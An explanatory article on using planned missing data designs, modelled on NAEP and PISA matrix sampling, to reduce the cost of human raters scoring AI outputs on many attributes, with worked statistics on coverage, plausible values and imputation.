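# Planned missing data designs for collecting human feedback on many attributes

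## Why raters cannot score everything, and what planned missing data means

In a planned missing data design, a researcher asks each person only some of the questions, chosen beforehand by a known random rule. Because the researcher knows the rule, statistical methods can recover much of what a full questionnaire would have provided. Testing agencies use these designs to cover a whole school subject without testing any one pupil all day, and survey researchers use them to shorten questionnaires. People who judge AI outputs face a similar problem when they have to score each output on many qualities.

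In a typical task, a Kenyan nurse writes up a patient's case and asks for advice, and a language model writes a reply. A family physician then scores the reply from 1 to 5 on each of eleven attributes, including agreement with medical guidelines, accuracy, clarity, likelihood of harm, severity of harm and omission of critical information. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with six physicians and 507 cases. Five models and a human clinician replied to each case, and two physicians scored each reply. The physicians gave about 66,600 scores between 4 and 29 August 2025, or roughly 550 each per weekday.

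The Kenyan scores are used both to compare systems and to audit their safety, since a reply can be clear and relevant but still dangerous. In a larger comparison, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models side by side, then chose the better one, or declared a tie, on four attributes and overall. Developers also use ratings to train reward models, which learn to predict human judgments so that the predictions can be used to train a language model. For this purpose, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three raters score every response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In all of these projects, every rater judged every attribute.

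### What full scoring costs

With N outputs, R raters per output and K attributes, full collection needs N × R × K scores. Even a small project can need thousands. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), twenty raters scored thirty machine-made illustrated explanations on seven attributes, for a total of 4,200 judgments. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 11,500 Russian-language replies, with about 16 attributes applying to each. Its experts also had to justify every score in writing, and needed 3.1 minutes per attribute and 50 minutes per reply. The work took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, at a wage of under $11 an hour.

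Specialists cost more. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) paid Rwandan doctors $9.17 per assessment on an eleven-attribute form much like the Kenyan one. They calculated that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) likewise describes human evaluation as a much bigger bottleneck than running the models for a benchmark of mental-health conversations.

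A shorter form saves less time than the simple product implies, because a rater has to read the whole output no matter how many attributes they score. If reading takes r minutes and each score takes s minutes, total time is N × R × (r + K × s). For example, if reading takes four minutes and each score takes half a minute, a rater needs ten minutes to read an output and score twelve attributes, and seven minutes to read it and score six. Halving the form therefore saves 30% of the time. The saving should be closer to half where each score requires a separate search through the text and a written reason, as in the Russian project.

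A project can also save rater time by asking for something simpler. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a piece of legal work against a list of criteria, and 1.92 minutes to say which of two pieces they preferred. The preferences also recovered the intended order of quality much better, although the researchers associate about two thirds of the preferences' advantage over chance with document length. However, a preference doesn't show why one output is better, and Yang and colleagues still see a place for criteria where someone needs to audit a system point by point. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor to HelpSteer2, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a single overall preference with a short justification.

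A project can also drop attributes. Petrova and colleagues ran a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 attributes, found that participants barely distinguished many of them, and kept four broad ones. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943, so one of the two looks nearly redundant. But a high correlation can also come from a halo effect, in which the rater's general impression influences every score. In that case the attributes may differ more than their scores do. Martynov and colleagues merged overlapping criteria in advance and often had different panels of experts score different criteria for the same reply. They found no correlation above 0.13 between any two criteria. Dropping one from a list like that loses information that the others cannot supply.

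### What long forms do to answers

Scoring many attributes costs money, and it also tires raters, who then give worse answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that collecting labels for AI training closely resembles running a survey, and that AI researchers should borrow from survey methodology, the study of how to collect survey data well. In the account they draw on, a careful respondent understands the question, searches memory, forms an answer and fits it to the available options. This is hard work, and many respondents take shortcuts by settling for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. A respondent may pick the first reasonable option, or choose the same position on the scale all the way down a grid of questions. Some learn to answer "no" where a "yes" would bring follow-up questions.

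Such shortcuts become more common as surveys get longer. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting*, randomised the order of questions in surveys lasting two to three hours, so that the same question came early for some households and late for others. An additional hour of survey time raised the probability of skipping a question by 10 to 64% and lowered reported food spending by 25%. There is no agreed safe length. Slides from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), *Does Survey Duration Affect Data Quality* (2026), describe data quality as improving up to a moderate interview length and then declining, with the turning point depending on the module and the respondent.

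The evidence from labelling is similar but thinner. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, most clearly for two of the three annotators. *DeepFact* (2026) describes attention fading over sessions with hundreds of fact-checking decisions. Both concern long sessions, but a form designer needs to know whether scoring twelve attributes per output produces worse scores than scoring four. The evidence on that still comes largely from surveys. Eckman and colleagues point out that a survey ends when the questions run out, while labellers often continue until they choose to stop. A rater with a shorter form may therefore rate more outputs and end the day just as tired.

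### Leaving gaps by rule

Suppose a developer wants scores on twelve attributes and sorts them into three blocks of four, where a block is a group of attributes that raters always receive together. A form is the set of blocks that one rater receives for one output. With two blocks to a form, there are three possible forms:

| | Block A: accuracy, completeness, reasoning, relevance | Block B: clarity, tone, length, format | Block C: likelihood of harm, severity of harm, bias, privacy |
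|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | yes | yes | gap |
| Form 2 | yes | gap | yes |
| Form 3 | gap | yes | yes |

Each time a rater opens an output, the software picks one of the forms with equal probability. The rater gives eight scores instead of twelve, and each attribute receives a score two thirds of the time.

Averages are still easy to estimate when scores are missing by design. Relationships between attributes are harder to estimate and depend on pair coverage, the share of cases in which two given attributes are both observed. Accuracy and completeness sit in the same block, so their pair coverage is 2/3. Accuracy and tone appear together only on Form 1, so theirs is 1/3. In general, if each form contains m of b blocks and every combination is equally likely, a single attribute has coverage m/b and a pair from different blocks has coverage m(m − 1) / [b(b − 1)]. With one block per form (m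 = 1), raters in this example give two thirds fewer scores, but no rater scores accuracy and tone on the same output, so the scores contain no direct evidence of how a rater's view of accuracy relates to that rater's view of tone.

Planned missing data also requires an analysis method that can handle incomplete records. *DUALVIEW* (2026), a method for predicting several ratings of a text at once, uses conversations with seven attribute ratings each and excludes any conversation with a missing rating. Under the design in the table, this rule would exclude the entire dataset, because no form includes every attribute.

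### Why the rule should be random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Y_obs denotes the observed scores, Y_mis the missing scores, and M the pattern of gaps.

Data are missing completely at random when the pattern of missing scores is unrelated to any score, observed or missing: P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(M). The random draw of forms above is an example. The observed scores for each attribute are a random sample of the full set, so their plain average is an unbiased estimate of the full set's average.

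Data are missing at random, a weaker condition with a confusingly similar name, when the pattern of missing data depends only on what was observed: P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(M | Y_obs). For example, raters might first mark each reply as risky or not, and the software might then ask about severity of harm for every risky reply but only one in ten of the others. The plain average of the severity scores would make the system look too dangerous. The analyst can correct this by counting each score from the other replies ten times, because the risk mark is recorded for every reply.

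Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens if a rater skips the accuracy score whenever she cannot verify a claim, and unverifiable claims are more often false. The remaining scores then overstate the model's accuracy by an amount that cannot be determined from those scores. Real cases are hard to classify. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) reports skip rates of 69% and 63% for two specialised teaching competencies and calls the responses "missing but not at random". The rates alone do not establish this, because if skipping depended only on the competency, which is recorded, the gaps would technically be missing at random. They would be missing not at random if, within a competency, evaluators tended to skip the tasks they would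 have scored differently.

Assigning attributes at random meets the first condition because the draw does not depend on the output, the rater or any score. This applies only to the gaps that the assignment rule creates, and a rater can still skip an attribute on her form. The rule also assumes that a score does not depend on the other attributes on the form, but experiments have shown that how questions are arranged and ordered can change labels.

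AI evaluations have divided attributes among raters before. Martynov and colleagues, for example, did so by expertise, giving criteria tied to a style of writing to the panel for that style, and general criteria to editors and crowd workers. This is sensible if editors judge language better. But a harsh panel lowers the scores on its own attributes, and unless panels overlap, readers can't tell whether low scores reflect a harsh panel or worse outputs. No published study appears to have split attributes at random among raters of language-model outputs and compared the result with full collection, so the expected gains in precision are extrapolated from testing and surveys.

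### Three directions for gaps

A test produces a table with a row for each pupil and a column for each question, and a planned missing data design leaves some cells empty. Complete feedback data would have a score for every combination of output, rater and attribute, and a design can leave gaps along any of these three dimensions.

Projects already leave many gaps in two of these directions, raters and outputs. About 1,000 raters worked on HelpSteer2 and an average of 3.41 scored each sample, so the data cover roughly one in 300 of the possible pairings of rater and sample. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe this as common practice: labelling projects collect about three ratings on each of thousands of data points, whereas surveys typically collect full answers on fewer. Projects also sample outputs. Mwaniki and colleagues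 drew their 507 cases from a pool of 5,107. Petrova and colleagues let an algorithm choose which models to pair, favouring contests whose result was most uncertain given the results so far, so the unplayed contests are missing at random but not missing completely at random. Projects usually collect scores on every attribute. Leaving out an attribute saves less time than leaving out an output or a rater, because the rater still has to read the output.

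Unlike a pupil's answers, which measure the pupil, a rater's scores are meant to measure the output, so a second rater can score the attributes the first left out. If three raters take Forms 1, 2 and 3 for the same reply, every attribute receives two scores on that reply. Pair coverage is then complete if a "case" means an output, but it is still only 1/3 for accuracy and tone if a case means one rater's reading of an output. Correlations between scores from different raters avoid one person's halo effect, but they come out lower than the true relationship because the raters disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces such disagreement to the instance, the annotator and the context together.

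### Four goals that need different data

How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for. To estimate the average of an attribute, such as the overall accuracy of a system's replies, a project needs only enough scores on a random sample of outputs. Pair coverage is irrelevant, so a form with a single attribute would do.

Estimating the correlation between two attributes requires pair coverage for that pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly as attributes are added. The 30 attributes in the pilot by Petrova and colleagues form 435 pairs, and the factor analysis that reduced the attributes to four used all 435 correlations.

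Estimating the score of a single output is the most demanding goal. An auditor deciding whether a particular medical reply is safe gains little from knowing that similar replies usually are. A statistical model can predict a missing harm score from the reply's other scores, but the prediction is uncertain. Where a mistake could injure someone, it is better to include harm on every rating form.

Missing scores are less of a problem when the goal is to train a model. Eckman and colleagues write that labelling aims to learn patterns that predict labels for outputs nobody has rated yet, whereas a survey aims to describe a population. A reward model with one prediction per attribute can learn accuracy from some outputs and tone from others, with the missing scores left out of the training error. Because the model needs to predict well on new outputs, a larger, more varied set of partly scored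 outputs could be better for training than a smaller complete one.

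## The US National Assessment: giving each pupil only some of the test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) surveys what American pupils know in reading, mathematics and other subjects. It began testing in 1969, and Congress now requires it. NAEP publishes results for the country and for groups of pupils, but never for individual pupils. *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts* (2026), a chapter on similar tests that compare countries, notes that specialists often call such tests group-score assessments for this reason. Because no pupil receives a score, pupils in the same room can answer different questions.

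### From item sampling to the 1983 redesign

The statistician Frederic Lord tried out the idea on real data in *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling* (1961). He considered a 70-question test that needed norms, meaning a distribution of scores against which to compare later test-takers, for a population of 1,000 people. Either 100 people could take the whole test, or each of the 1,000 could answer a different sample of seven questions. Both plans produce 7,000 answers, but the second usually came slightly closer to the true distribution. Lord called the second plan item sampling, but researchers now usually call it matrix sampling because it samples both the people and the questions.

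The advantage arises because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Suppose n pupils from a large population answer k questions each, and every question receives the same number of answers. The average share of correct answers then has variance σ_p²/n + σ_e²/(nk), where σ_p² is the variance between pupils and σ_e² is the remaining variance of a single answer. If the total number of answers, nk, stays at 7,000, adding pupils shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With illustrative values of 0.02 for σ_p² and 0.2 for σ_e², the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 pupils and 0.7 for 1,000. Lord's gain was probably smaller because norms describe the whole distribution, and one person's place in it is hard to estimate from seven answers.

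Lord's comparison holds the number of answers constant, which is reasonable for a test made of short separate questions. For AI outputs, this leaves out the time spent reading. At four minutes of reading per output and half a minute per score, as in the earlier example, twelve scores on each of 100 outputs take 1,000 minutes, while one score on each of 1,200 outputs takes 5,400 minutes.

Lord derived error formulas for such designs in *Item Sampling in Test Theory and in Research Design* (1965) and showed that the designs could make studies of group averages more efficient. Gonzalez and Rutkowski report in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments* that Lord suggested balancing the combinations of questions in 1965, and that Thomas Knapp found in 1968 that a balanced design estimated averages, variances and reliability very efficiently.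 Shorter forms can also increase participation. In the 1980s, two researchers mailed school principals either a full questionnaire or one with only a sample of the questions, and significantly more principals returned the shorter one.

NAEP used matrix sampling from the start, but a tape recording read the questions aloud and set the pace, so everyone in a room had to answer the same ones. Pupils in one school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so thirty answers to a question from one room give less information than thirty from thirty schools. In 1983 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), where Lord worked, took over NAEP with a new plan, which Messick, Beaton, Lord and colleagues (1983) set out in *National Assessment of Educational Progress Reconsidered*. The plan gave pupils in the same room different questions, which made the tape recordings impossible to keep, as Kolen explains in *Issues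 in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*.

### Seven blocks on seven forms

ETS arranged the questions in a balanced incomplete block design. "Incomplete" means that no form (a booklet, in testing) contains every block, and "balanced" means that every pair of blocks appears together equally often. Gonzalez and Rutkowski give the seven-block version, which biologists had used in experiments before NAEP brought it into education. The table shows which blocks each form contains and in what order:

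| Form | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Block E | Block F | Block G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 2nd | – | 3rd | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | 1st | 2nd | – | 3rd | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 1st | 2nd | – | 3rd | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1st | 2nd | – | 3rd |
| 5 | 3rd | – | – | – | 1st | 2nd | – |
| 6 | – | 3rd | – | – | – | 1st | 2nd |
| 7 | 2nd | – | 3rd | – | – | – | 1st |

Each block appears on three forms, once in each position. Block A shares its three forms with B and D, with E and F, and with G and C, so it appears with each of the other six blocks exactly once. In general, if there are v blocks with k on each form, and each block appears on r forms, then every pair can appear together λ times only if r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1). In this design, 3 × 2 = 1 × 6. The equation rules out many convenient layouts. With six blocks, three to a form, each pair has to appear together twice,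 which takes ten forms.

If 2,100 pupils take the seven forms in equal numbers, each question receives 900 answers. For any two questions from different blocks, 300 pupils answer both, so pair coverage is 1/7. Printing all 35 possible sets of three blocks would give the same coverage but require 28 more forms.

Some pairs of blocks have to go unobserved when there are many blocks and little time. The 2007 round of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, had 215 mathematics questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. Its designers put them into 14 blocks and gave each pupil two. Each block appeared on two forms, so only 14 of the 91 possible pairs of blocks appeared together. That is enough to connect the blocks in a chain, but researchers cannot directly calculate a correlation between questions whose blocks never share a form. NAEP sometimes leaves pairs unobserved too. Its mostly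 digital tests since 2017 use either fully or partially balanced designs and take about an hour and a half of each pupil's time, according to *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design*, published by NCES, the US statistics agency responsible for NAEP.

Balancing positions spreads the effect of tiredness evenly across blocks, since every block comes last equally often, but it does not cancel every context effect. In the table, A comes before B on Form 1 and never after it, so if the questions in A make those in B easier, no other form offsets the advantage. Gonzalez and Rutkowski advise treating the same questions in a new order as a different form until there is evidence that the order makes no difference.

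NAEP "spirals" the forms so that each one reaches the right mix of pupils. Staff stack the forms in a repeating sequence, 1 to 7 and then 1 again, and hand them out from the top. In a class of 28, four pupils receive each form, so a good teacher or a noisy corridor affects all seven forms about equally. *BIB Spiraling*, an explanation from the American Institutes for Research, says that every block and every pair of blocks goes to a representative sample of pupils. A rating project could rotate the forms within each rater's queue in the same way, so that a harsh rater would lower the scores on every attribute by similar amounts.

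### From a few answers to a group average

A pupil with Form 1 and a pupil with Form 3 have only block D in common. If the other blocks differ in difficulty, their percentages of correct answers are not comparable. ETS links the forms with an item response model, which describes how likely a pupil with a given skill is to answer a given question correctly. In the version that Gonzalez and Rutkowski use, the probability is

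P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where θ is the pupil's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger pupils. With a = 1, a pupil whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose skill is a point higher has a 73% chance. Each question keeps the same a and b on every form. Block D therefore ties Forms 1, 3 and 4 together, other blocks tie in the rest, and software can place all the questions and pupils on one scale.

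NAEP originally published results question by question, and its move to putting a whole subject on one scale was controversial. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, recounts that Ralph Tyler, one of NAEP's founders, was dismayed by the change, and that two other critics called the reading scale "a fiction". Stedman also points to NAEP reports in which percentages correct and scale scores showed similar trends, so the scale seems to have worked reasonably well for tracking change.

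NAEP's scale works less well as a model for AI feedback. Its reading blocks all measure reading, so a pupil who isn't given block C still answers other questions about the same skill. A rater who isn't asked about accuracy has usually scored only other attributes, such as tone. An item response model can link such forms if several questions measure each attribute, or if the attributes largely reflect one common quality. The model would be a poor fit for the nearly unrelated criteria in the Russian evaluation by Martynov and colleagues.

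It is also hard to estimate one pupil's skill (θ) from a few answers. If a pupil gets every question right, the model fits better and better as θ rises, so the best estimate is infinite. Many pupils in 1984 had only about a dozen reading questions, and perfect or very poor results were more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Leaving those pupils out would have distorted the comparisons that NAEP is meant to provide. *Inferences About Latent Populations From Complex Samples* (Mislevy, 1985) avoided the problem by describing each pupil's skill with a probability distribution instead of a single number.

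To build the distribution, an analyst first fits a regression that predicts skill from background variables x, such as sex, ethnic group and parents' education. The regression gives a normal distribution with mean β′x and variance σ². The analyst then combines it with the pupil's answers:

p(θ | answers, x) ∝ P(answers | θ) × N(θ; β′x, σ²)

In Gonzalez and Rutkowski's simulation, for example, pupils came from richer and poorer families, with average skills of +0.707 and −0.707 and a variance of 0.5 within each group. If one pupil from each group gave the same answers, and those answers pointed to a skill of 0 with an error variance of 0.5, the answers and the group average would carry equal weight. The distribution would then centre on +0.354 for the richer pupil and −0.354 for the poorer one.

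Using family background to estimate a pupil's score would be an unfair way to mark an exam, but it gives the right group averages. If the analyst ignored family background and used one distribution for everybody, with mean 0 and variance 1, every estimate would move a third of the way towards the overall average, and the true gap of 1.414 between the groups would come out as 0.943. The regression prevents this shrinkage only for groups defined by the variables it includes.

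Finally, the analyst draws several random values, traditionally five, from each pupil's distribution. These are called plausible values. To estimate the share of pupils above some level, the analyst computes the share once with each set of draws and averages the results. The differences between the results show how much uncertainty comes from not measuring skill directly. *Randomization-Based Inferences About Latent Variables From Complex Samples* (Mislevy, 1988) takes this procedure from multiple imputation, which fills each gap in survey data several times. *Estimating Population Characteristics From Sparse Matrix Samples of Item Responses* (Mislevy, Beaton and colleagues, 1992) describes the assessment's method as a whole.

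Random draws may seem a strange choice when the centre of each distribution is a better guess. But a set of best guesses is less spread out than the truth. Gonzalez and Rutkowski gave 4,000 simulated pupils between 8 and 56 questions each, and used the centre of each pupil's distribution as an estimate. These are averages over 100 simulations:

| Questions per pupil | Average skill (true value −0.010) | Standard deviation (true value 0.994) |
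|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.007 | 0.872 |
| 16 | 0.010 | 0.933 |
| 24 | 0.012 | 0.956 |
| 56 | 0.015 | 0.984 |

In the simulation, eight questions recovered the average as well as 56 did. But with eight questions the estimates were too close together, so they undercounted very weak and very strong pupils. Using plausible values restored the spread. The simulation did not include order or position effects, however, so it shows only how the method performs when its assumptions hold.

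### Labels for a single output

Eight questions also give only a rough estimate of one pupil's skill. In the eight-question row, the true skills have a variance of 0.988 and the estimates have a variance of 0.760. The difference of 0.228 is roughly the variance left around each estimate. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48, nearly half that of the whole population. With 24 questions, the standard deviation around each estimate falls to about 0.27.

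A plausible value should never serve as the label for a single AI output, because it is a random draw, and a second draw for the same reply might be a point higher. If a label is unavoidable, the centre of the distribution is a better choice, along with its margin of error. But the centre has the same problem as the exam marks above. If the regression includes which system wrote each reply, two replies with identical scores will receive different predictions when one came from a system that usually does worse. This is correct for comparing the systems but misleading for deciding whether to show a particular reply to a patient. Leaving the system out of the regression treats the two replies alike, but makes the systems look more similar than they are.

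A pupil's total score can still be predicted from part of a test when the questions have a lot in common. *Estimating Total Test Scores from Partial Scores in a Matrix Sampling Design* compares six ways to make this prediction, using 450 pupils' answers to 60 mental arithmetic questions. Three gave fairly good estimates. The paper recommends one of these as the most robust, a regression that uses the correlations between overlapping parts of the test. Mental arithmetic is a favourable case because someone who adds well probably subtracts well too. The attributes of a reply may not be so closely related, since a clear reply can be unsafe.

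In 1988 an expert panel recommended that NAEP collect enough data for individual estimates, mainly so that researchers could study differences among pupils and schools. The Education Department refused because of the cost and proposed limiting the test to an hour. The panel had met because of a more urgent problem with the new design.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

In 1987 NAEP's staff compared the reading results from 1986 with those from 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial fall for 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement for 13-year-olds. Reading ability across a whole country rarely changes much in two years, and it was hard to think of anything that would harm the reading of 9- and 17-year-olds but not 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's executive director calling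 the results "a real mystery". Officials held the results back for more than five months.

The test design also changed between 1984 and 1986. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the year, and a move to four subjects. Some 1984 forms had combined reading with writing. In 1986 the other subjects were mathematics, science and computer competence, so pupils answered the old reading questions alongside questions on different subjects.

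Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the test, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from existing data. They therefore knew only the sum of the real change and the effect of the new design.

The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts under Edward Haertel of Stanford. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), the panel found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils had also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had mainly hurt weaker readers. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been too high, because tougher graduation rules could have pushed weak 17-year-olds out of school before the test. One member, the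 Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that, for example, a move away from phonics might have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

To separate the two explanations, NAEP gave the 1984 version of the test to some samples of pupils in 1988 and the 1986 version to others. Since all these pupils took the test in the same year, a difference between comparable samples had to come from the test. As an invented example, suppose the average was 100 in 1984 on the old version and 90 in 1986 on the new one. If pupils in 1988 average 100 on the old version and 92 on the new, the new version lowers scores by 8 points. The change in design then accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost, and the other 2 reflect a real decline in reading.

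Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990) in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. In their analysis, the steep drops largely disappeared and the slight rise for 13-year-olds became a slight fall. This suggests that the new design had raised scores at that age and lowered them at the other two, so no single correction would have worked for all three.

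These results are strong evidence against Chall's explanation, which would require schools to have damaged pupils' reading and then repaired it within four years. It is less clear which change caused the drop in scores. Zwick and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that pupils had met the 1984 questions in a different context, but said the results were not fully understood. Zwick (1992) later attributed the drop only "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions. The correction assumes that the new version affected pupils in 1986 and 1988 equally. It also uses four sample averages where a direct comparison uses two, so with samples of equal size the standard error is about 1.4 times as large. NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its reading trend.

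### Keeping the measure fixed

Zwick and colleagues concluded from the episode, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Later guidance from NCES, *Context Effects*, is stricter about what has to stay fixed. It notes that item response models assume a question's position, neighbours and time limit do not matter, but in practice they always do to some extent. The resulting errors can be unacceptably large when measuring small changes over time. The remedy is to present the questions on identical forms, with the same timing and conditions.

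But a test that never changes goes out of date. Kolen describes how NAEP responded by running two tests, a main one that could follow changes in teaching and a long-term trend test that kept the same forms and procedures. This is expensive, and the two tests sometimes give different results. In science in 1996, the median boy among the oldest pupils outscored the median girl on both tests, but the gap relative to the spread of scores was about 0.35 on the trend test and 0.22 on the main one. Kolen thought the trend test's heavier use of multiple choice might be part of the reason. He saw promise in the cheaper option of keeping one test and running the old and new versions side by side whenever NAEP made a change.

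A question can become easier or harder over time even if its wording stays the same. Kolen cites Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils had learned more science.

A developer who switches from full to split forms between two versions of a model would have the same problem as NAEP in 1987, because a lower score for clarity could come from the new model or from the new form. NAEP could not retest the pupils of 1984, but the old model's replies still exist, and raters can score a random sample of them on the new forms. It is better to mix these with the new model's replies and give both to the same raters, since raters' standards can also change over time.

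## PISA: splitting a questionnaire about pupils' attitudes

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) gives pupils different test forms, much as NAEP does, and has also tried splitting a questionnaire about pupils' lives and opinions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, started PISA in 2000 to compare how well 15-year-olds read, do mathematics and understand science. According to the OECD's *Reader's Guide*, the 2025 round includes data from 91 countries and economies. After the test, pupils spend about half an hour answering questions about their homes, schools and attitudes.

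PISA measures most attitudes with a scale, a set of similar questions whose answers combine into one score. In 2006, it had scales for confidence in science and for awareness of environmental issues. Each scale measures something different, so the scales resemble the attributes of an AI output more closely than NAEP's reading questions do. A pupil's confidence in science only weakly predicts her awareness of environmental issues, just as a reply's tone only weakly predicts its accuracy.

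### Three forms in 2012

Until 2012, every pupil in PISA received the same half-hour questionnaire, which was too short for everything researchers wanted to ask. PISA tests several subjects, and each has its own set of attitudes that might help explain the results. In most countries, performance also varies more among pupils than among schools, so researchers need a lot of information about individual pupils to explain it.

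In 2012 PISA became the first large educational assessment to split its questionnaire in a main survey. Every pupil answered a common part. PISA divided the remaining scales into three blocks and gave each pupil two of the blocks, which produces the same three forms as in the example with twelve attributes. A pupil answered either all the questions on one of these scales or none of them. If the common part and the three blocks each take ten minutes, for instance, a 30-minute questionnaire can cover 40 minutes of questions.

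Anything the analysts need for every pupil belongs in the common part. Researchers who tried out a split on PISA's 2006 data used the common part for the variables PISA uses to report its results, such as age, gender, parents' education and occupation, immigration status and the language spoken at home.

### How a missing attitude can change a mathematics score

Splitting the attitude questions can affect the mathematics results, because PISA, like NAEP, publishes plausible values drawn from a regression that uses the questionnaire answers as background variables. The item response model can use whatever test answers a pupil gave, but the regression needs a value for every background variable, so analysts have to fill the gaps in the questionnaire first.

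PISA's analysts usually handled missing values crudely, replacing each with the country's average and adding a second variable equal to 1 if the value was missing and 0 otherwise. They then condensed all the background variables into fewer components that kept 95% of the variance. This worked when a few pupils skipped a question, but a split questionnaire would leave values missing for a third or half of all pupils.

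During the 2012 round, researchers tested how much this mattered by deleting answers from the 2006 data, which PISA had collected without a split. For nine very different countries, they simulated a questionnaire with two forms, each containing the common part and about half of the other scales. In the balanced version, the two halves had similar average correlations with science results. In the unbalanced version, the scales most closely related to science results were all on one form. They drew new plausible values using only the common part, using both forms together in one regression, and using a separate regression for each form.

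The countries' average scores barely changed. In mathematics, they ranged from 370 in Colombia to 547 in Hong Kong, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points, and every change was close to zero. The standard deviations changed more. In science, seven of these changes were larger than the standard error in any of the countries, and all seven came from the unbalanced version. In reading, nineteen changes were that large.

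The largest shift in any percentile was 17 points, for the weakest readers in Colombia under the unbalanced version. The researchers dismissed it because such estimates have standard errors of 5 to 11 points. This is too generous, because they had said they would treat a difference larger than its standard error as substantive, and 17 is larger than 11. Both analyses also used the same pupils, so chance in sampling cannot explain the gap.

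Still, the test results changed little overall, even when the regression used only the common part. The researchers explain that two hours of test answers already contain nearly all the available information about a pupil's skill. An AI feedback project usually has only a few scores per output, so its estimates would depend more on the background variables and on how the analyst fills the gaps in them.

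### Relationships are harder to preserve

The OECD also wants to know how attitudes relate to performance. In the reanalysis of the 2006 data, about 2 to 3% of 3,480 correlations between questionnaire scales and test results changed by more than 0.03. Most of these came from the unbalanced version, and nearly all were weaker than the originals.

Kaplan and Su (2016) reported less encouraging results in *On Matrix Sampling and Imputation of Context Questionnaires*. They ran three studies of split questionnaires, the first with data from PISA 2012, and filled the gaps by imputation. One of their methods, predictive mean matching, fills a gap with the real answer of another pupil whose predicted answer is similar. It recovered the distribution of test scores quite accurately, but the correlations between the attitude scales and the test scores were biased. Kaplan and Su suspected that this happened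 because the imputation model had left out the test scores.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The reanalysis of the 2006 data calculated each correlation only from pupils who had answered the questions on that scale. Because the forms were assigned at random, those pupils were a representative sample, and leaving out the others reduced precision but caused little bias. Kaplan and Su's correlations also included imputed answers, which weakened any relationship that the imputation model missed.

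### Matching the imputation to the analysis

Suppose that enjoyment of mathematics has a correlation of 0.40 with mathematics scores, and that a third of pupils were not asked about enjoyment. An analyst fills each gap with a random draw from the answers of the other pupils. The imputed answers have the right average and the right spread, but no relationship with the scores. The correlation in the completed data is therefore

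2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.27

With half the answers missing it would fall to 0.20.

Better predictors help only partly. Suppose the analyst predicts enjoyment from family background, which correlates 0.30 with enjoyment and 0.40 with mathematics scores. The imputed answers then correlate 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 with the scores, and the correlation in the completed data is 2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.12 = 0.31. If the analyst includes the mathematics scores among the predictors and adds the right amount of random noise to each prediction, the correlation stays at 0.40.

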